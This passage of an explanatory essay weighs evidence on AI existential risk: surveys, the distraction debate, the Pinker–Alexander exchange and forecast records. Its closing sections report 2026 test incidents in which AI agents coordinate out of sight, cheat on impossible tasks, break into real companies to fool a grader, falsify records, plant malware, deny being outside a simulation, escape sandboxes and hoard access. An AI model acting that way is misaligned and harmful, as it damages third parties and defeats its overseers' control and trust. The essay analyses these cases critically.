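Nobody knows how many effective altruists there are, so the survey's organisers can't draw a random sample. They suspect that less involved people are less likely to answer. Participation has also dropped, from 3,245 people answering the question about gender in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024. The survey probably describes committed members better than less involved ones. A group this narrow may well have blind spots, so it matters whether people outside it reach similar conclusions.

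### What AI researchers say about extinction

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that focuses on existential risk. In October 2023 it offered payment to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals if they took the survey, and about 15% replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that each respondent answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

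| What would cause the disaster | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Such a disaster can't be more likely to come from losing control of AI than from AI in general, yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. The gap is smaller than it looks, because many people answer in round numbers. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 47% for AI in general and 51% for loss of control. That small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%, so the median is an unreliable headline figure.

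*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean answer to the first question as 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. Katja Grace, who led the survey, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant to assign to literal extinction.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that the survey was biased towards an alarmist view, for example because researchers who fear AI might have been keener to reply. Grace answers that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She also found the same median, 5%, among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

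This is a strong reply to the charge that worried researchers skewed the result, but it also means some answers were guesses by people who had barely considered the subject. Guesses like these can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one study that Grace discusses, people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning. She knows of no other study that found an effect this large.

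Results also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand, in answer to a question adapted from Grace's. People who go to such events are not typical, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys. AI Impacts repeated its survey of researchers in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, so its much-quoted 5% predates AI agents that could do a day's work.

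### What worries researchers most

A larger survey seems to point the other way. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3.4% named existential risk, and another 4.0% named alignment and control. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%) were all more common. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology". They object that asking experts for probabilities, as Grace's survey did, hides how uncertain the experts are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

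The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern 11 possible developments deserved, and 86% of researchers said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the share of researchers who expressed extreme concern. Yet 70% of researchers wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

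Only a small part of the field responded to either survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They sent 99,516 invitations and analysed 4,260 replies, or 4.3%. Their respondents could differ from the rest of the field in ways nobody has measured.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports more recent opinions from 272 experts, who answered three rounds of questions in late 2025. They thought that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business went on as usual. But "catastrophe" included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Even with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and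 the centralisation of power. These five include both dangers that people in AI safety emphasise and harms that their critics say they neglect.

### Why experts disagree

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks it is effectively zero. To find out why experts are so far apart, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity.)

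Field found two clusters of beliefs among experts. Some see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off any that misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others expect AI to become an uncontrollable agent with a drive to preserve itself. In the survey, 51% agreed that such a drive would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

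The experts agreed more about whether the subject deserves attention. Of them, 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must therefore hold both views, which are consistent because a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern.

The experts who were least worried also knew least about the theory of AI safety. Almost two-thirds had never heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that different goals call for the same means, or had heard of it but knew nothing more about it. Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts should come first. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, so the worry may come before the knowledge. Field also tested familiarity with only four terms, and Yudkowsky coined one of them, "coherent extrapolated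 volition". Familiarity with that term may reflect contact with rationalists as much as expertise.

The sample was also small and uneven. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the few safety researchers among them came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field was affiliated with.

Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that some advanced AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. The median researcher gave only one trait less than an even chance. That trait was taking actions to gain power, which matters a great deal to the case for extinction.

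### How widely the public shares the fear

Forlini reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Majorities this large must include many people who would dislike the politics of effective altruism.

These polls do not show how strong the fear is. "A moderate risk" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another, and people can tell a pollster they are concerned without having to act on it. The polls are also weak evidence about the danger itself, because few members of the public can check what AI will be able to do.

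The public's agreement may also not be independent of the movements, because rationalists and effective altruists have spent two decades spreading this fear and some heads of AI companies have repeated it. Asking whether people know the movement's name, as Rethink Priorities did in a 2024 survey of 4,890 US adults, would not be enough to test this, because people can pick up an idea from the news without learning where it came from.

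Some evidence suggests that the movement's message is not very persuasive. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to involve the public in AI policy, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting mobilisation. They find that concern rises when people hear about more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. This makes it harder to attribute the poll results to a few campaigners, though people can believe a warning without acting on it.

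Language models' answers are an extreme example of agreement that is not independent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put Grace's question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. But these models learned from much of the same human writing, so their answers are closer to one opinion than to 241 independent ones.

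### The distraction argument

Gebru regards extinction warnings as a diversion by people who have also put large sums into AI companies. In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They argued that such talk encourages countries to race for powerful AI and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, quotes the editors' view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". David Thorstad adds that politicians can use distant dangers to distract from their failure to deal with present ones.

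Swoboda and colleagues set out four effects that this argument attributes to talk of extinction:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies turn public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet.

Together, these effects are supposed to leave existing harms neglected.

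Swoboda and colleagues think that most of this lacks support. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains that growth more simply than fear does. Executives have also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the dangers. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs.

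The total attention paid to AI's dangers can also grow. A politician who starts to worry about extinction may become more willing to regulate AI of every kind. However, Swoboda and colleagues accept that some choices conflict. Removing prejudice from AI's training data, for example, may help people now but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

Their examples show that politicians can act on existing harms while other people talk about extinction, but not how much more politicians would have done without that talk. Newsom's veto is awkward for both sides because it suggests that the fear had less power over legislation than critics suppose, but it came after lawmakers had already spent months on the bill.

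### What happened when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. The first experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

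Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence, a second read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

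Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings, in points on the scale. The last column gives the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

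| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
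| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people, their ratings of immediate harm would have fallen. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about immediate harm. Only one rating fell, in the second experiment, but the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Across all the groups in the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

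They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if they took the question literally, since the end of humanity would be far worse than misinformation. Some people may have treated "existential risk" as one more bad thing that AI might do. That possibility is also a reason for caution about the polls on AI and human survival. The first result in the table is another reason. If five headlines can raise the fear by a quarter of a point, years of news coverage may have raised it too, although the experiments did not test how long the effect lasts.

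### Lawmakers, journalists and funders

Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's announcement of the results that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. The experiments measured how individual readers respond, whereas Gebru and the editors of *Nature* are mainly concerned with institutions. A newspaper that prints a story about extinction has less space for one about biased software, and a minister who spends a day on rogue AI can't spend it on surveillance. To reproduce this trade-off, an experiment would have to compare people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms, rather than with people who read nothing.

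The evidence about lawmakers is mixed. Warnings of existential risk reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023, and featured prominently at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November. Swoboda and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, because international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later called the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

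The best way to test whether fear of extinction displaces journalism about present harms would be to count stories about bias, surveillance and labour abuse before and after a burst of stories about extinction, such as the one in the spring of 2023. Swoboda and colleagues instead cite Google searches related to AI ethics, which grew or held steady as the fear of extinction spread. This evidence is less direct because searches reflect what readers were curious about, and their interest might have grown faster without the competing stories about extinction.

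They also point out that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding. When Moskovitz and Tuna give more to AI safety, the money is more likely to come from the health and animal charities they also support than from researchers who study biased algorithms. But researchers in AI safety and AI ethics may compete for the same public research funding and university jobs. The number of safety papers at the main AI conferences has grown greatly since 2020, but that alone does not show that ethics research lost money or jobs.

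Hoes and Gilardi's participants all lived in the United States or Britain, so the experiments left out some of the people with most reason to complain. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy people in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and points to political misinformation in Kenya that predates language models. Participants still worried about immediate harms after reading the headlines, but they were probably thinking of harms in their own countries.

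## Forecasts and observed AI behaviour: whose expectations have held up?

Some public predictions about AI are now old enough to check. In the autumn of 2026, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander argued about what the results mean. Pinker thinks most scenarios of AI doom are preposterous, while Alexander thinks AI may well kill everyone. On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that debates reward put-downs and reduce a complex issue to two sides, so they argued in open letters and essays instead.

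Rationalists and effective altruists disagree with their critics about what AI will be able to do and what it will try to do. There is now plenty of evidence on the first question, but evidence on the second has only recently begun to accumulate.

### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

Pinker's main argument, set out in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, is that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, but it does not supply the goal. People often want to dominate one another because natural selection made them compete. Engineers design AI for other purposes, so he sees no reason why it should want to dominate people.

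Bostrom would accept much of this. His orthogonality thesis also says that intelligence does not determine a system's goals. But he expects a machine that does not value power for its own sake to seek it anyway, as a means to other goals. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a mock review of the exchange, Alexander also believes that a machine can have goals its builders did not intend. Pinker's argument is a good reply to people who imagine a power-hungry robot. To answer Bostrom, he would also need to show that power would not be useful to an AI, or that the AI would have good reasons not to take it.

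Pinker also objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people and on to an all-knowing superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026) replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that if this continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason for it to do so just below human ability. He adds that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, much as people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

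Both men may be right, since abilities can improve together but at different rates. Pinker's point about experiments is more useful for predicting timing, because it suggests that progress will be slower in medicine than in mathematics.

### Is safety different from doom?

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker calls the dangers of AI "real" but says that talk of doom may be counterproductive. He had argued in 2018 that AI is like other technologies, which engineers develop gradually and test before use. The subtitle of his second contribution to the exchange, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), separates AI safety from AI doom.

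Pinker's essay opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligence pretends to share human goals, helps to cure most diseases and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker remarks that 2027, which they had considered the most likely year, was about six weeks away. In the story, AI overtakes its makers in 2027, but the killing happens in mid-2030, so events in 2027 will not show whether that part was wrong.

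Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points", and they are certainly not measurements. Robbins points out that both men consider AI dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose a ban. To decide how strict the regulation should be, they each have to judge how likely a disaster is, even if they don't put a number on it.

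Engineers make cars safer by learning from crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method will fail with superintelligence because nobody would survive the first serious accident. If Pinker is right that AI will improve gradually, smaller accidents should give enough warning. The pace of progress and what AI has done in its first serious accidents therefore matter to both sides.

### How fast has AI improved?

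Alexander reviews Pinker's predictions in his letter. He says Pinker began doubting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would become much more intelligent. In a 2022 discussion, critics pointed out that GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander expected bigger models to stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

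Pinker was one of many who underestimated AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, so he belongs to the movement whose fears the results seem to support, but he also scored his own mistakes. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen.

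The table gives some of the forecasts and results that Todd reports. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are tests of difficult mathematics and programming.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
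| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The last row is the most striking. As Alexander notes in his letter, an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few people who predicted it, and the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

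Overall, AI progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, whose timeline many readers had considered wildly aggressive. At that pace, an event the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029.

Sceptics did better on the economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and there have been none. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's account of slow adoption predicts this. But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned readers not to take disappointment with one new model, GPT-5, as support for their view. Rapid progress in laboratories doesn't refute their view, since their main claim is about what happens afterwards.

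### What METR measured

Test scores have a ceiling, which makes them a poor guide to long-term progress. The evaluator METR instead estimates the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. It times people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

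On this measure, progress has been exponential, and Pinker's doubts in 2023 were mistaken. But other results in the report fit his view that intelligence is uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that required more judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI intensively on work that a computer can mark, but this is much harder when success depends on judgement or takes months to become clear.

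A separate METR study estimated how quickly AI capabilities are advancing at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the study's main result is that they are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the difference. Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* forecast. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

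### Predictions that came too early

Yudkowsky's early forecasts were poor. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, collected several of them on the effective altruists' forum. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and human extinction to follow by default. Around 2001 he thought his own small institute would build an AI that surpassed people, probably in about 2008 or 2010. He was in his early twenties and later abandoned these views. But years later he still did not foresee how far companies would get by training large neural networks.

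Yudkowsky has had successes too. In a disagreement recorded in 2021 and 2022, he gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, gave it 8%. Google DeepMind's AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One result at these odds is only modest evidence for Yudkowsky's way of thinking.

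The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists many older predictions that failed. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. I. J. Good's forecast for 2000 and Hans Moravec's for about 2010 also proved wrong.

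More recent optimists have also missed deadlines. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had reached verdicts on five prominent predictions and marked four as wrong. Those four included Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This is consistent with Todd's findings, because the site picks the boldest claims it can find, while he looked at what whole groups expected.

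A history of forecasts that came too early is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year, but it is much weaker evidence that the predicted event will never happen. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, though chess players who had concluded that it would never happen were more wrong than Simon and Newell.

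Forecasting AI progress well does not show that someone is right about the danger. The people who best predicted AI test scores did so by extending an existing trend. There is no such trend for AI takeovers, so their success is some reason to take their timelines seriously but very little reason to adopt their odds of extinction.

### What AI agents did during tests in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of cybersecurity exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to contact one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in breaking into the company Hugging Face.

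By one estimate, 30% to 40% of the exercises were impossible to solve as instructed. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the exercises. But they believed an automated grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them. Most attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how that grader worked. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

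The agents identified the attack as outside their instructions. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to join in, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access, rejecting it as manipulation. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person. They found falsified entries in about 7% of the records they examined. These were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader, not people.

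The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis because there was too much material for three people to read. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught their copy making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

Anthropic then searched its own records and, in late July, disclosed three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth. In all four, Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but an error in the test's setup had connected it to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not.

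When Anthropic reran parts of this case with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

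In September Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic was judging its own product, though METR has begun an independent investigation. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

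### Warning signs or ordinary faults?

On one reading, these incidents are early, fairly mild examples of what people in AI safety have predicted. The investigators had an AI classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack. It classified 66 as seeking shared infrastructure or login details that might be useful later. This looks like small-scale instrumental convergence in agents with no lust for power, although nobody checked the classification closely. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes similar behaviour in an earlier model, which used forbidden methods to finish its tasks and had no apparent hidden aim. It argues that a much more powerful model with the same habit might get rid of people to solve the climate crisis.

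On the other reading, the incidents happened because people made mistakes and supervised the software badly. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and let them reach a shared system. Anthropic's tests were unintentionally connected to the internet, and both companies had switched off safeguards that protect their public products. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes analysts who point out that the AI companies had prompted their models to hack, and who suspect that the disclosures were partly marketing. Anthropic initially described its incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that description in September, but still thinks proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

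Poor isolation cannot explain every incident. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Researchers told Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

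The two readings overlap, because faults in training can give a model bad habits. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of its public models in it. None of them attacked, but a version of Claude that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be more willing to cheat for rewards did so in 38% of runs. Pinker could call this an engineering fault that engineers can correct. Yudkowsky could answer that he expects AI systems to acquire aims nobody chose in just this way, by being trained to succeed. The important question is whether corrections will keep working as AI becomes more capable.

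### Observations that would tell them apart

The two readings lead to different expectations about future systems.

| What to observe | If these are ordinary faults | If this is the predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| Well-isolated tests with achievable tasks | Break-ins almost disappear | Agents still cross boundaries when it helps them |
| More capable models | Misconduct falls as training improves | Misconduct grows or becomes harder to detect |
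| Access that an agent has gained, after its task ends | The agent leaves it unused | The agent keeps it or extends it |
| An unmistakable order to stop | The agent stops | The agent delays, evades the order or lies |

So far the evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's re-creation of the most serious case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. In ordinary software tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its isolated environment in 59% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Pinker would expect this kind of improvement from normal engineering. But the newer models took harmful action in the re-creation only after correctly stating that it was a simulation, so their behaviour there may be weak evidence of what they would do when they thought the consequences were real.

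The OpenAI agents are harder to dismiss on the third point. Some that were about to finish passed their discoveries on to others, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain situations, which may explain this. If agents started preserving access for future copies of themselves without such training or instruction, that would be strong evidence for the more worrying reading. Investigators would also need to look for this behaviour in real use, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

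### Why survival so far is weak evidence

People have warned of an AI catastrophe for more than twenty years, and none has happened. Most of them, however, were predicting what a superintelligence would do, and nobody has built one. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), Yudkowsky's institute expects human extinction "if researchers build superintelligent AI" with anything like current methods. Both those who think superintelligence would be fatal and those who think it would be harmless expected us to be alive in 2026, so our survival is not evidence for either view.

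Another problem with using past survival as evidence is that nobody would be left to record an extinction, so the historical record would show none even if the risk had been high. Smaller disasters would leave survivors to record them, so the absence of such disasters is some evidence about the systems we have had, but weaker evidence about systems with new abilities.

A prediction can be hard to test even when it has a date. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), which appeared in November, reports that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris saw perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would seriously disrupt ordinary life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. Suppose a reader thinks this estimate and an estimate of 0.1% are equally likely to be right. If the year passes quietly, the reader's confidence in the 20% estimate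 should fall only from 50% to about 44%, because that estimate still implies an 80% chance of a quiet year.

People who fear AI still need to make predictions that could fail. If they treat every quiet year as irrelevant and every incident as confirmation, no evidence can count against them. They need to say what they expect to see before a catastrophe, and some do. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to match the staff of a leading laboratory in 2027, which outsiders should be able to check if the companies let them. When Pinker turned down the debate, he suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions. A bet on human extinction could never pay out, but he and Alexander could bet on whether agents in well-isolated tests will still be breaking out a year from now.
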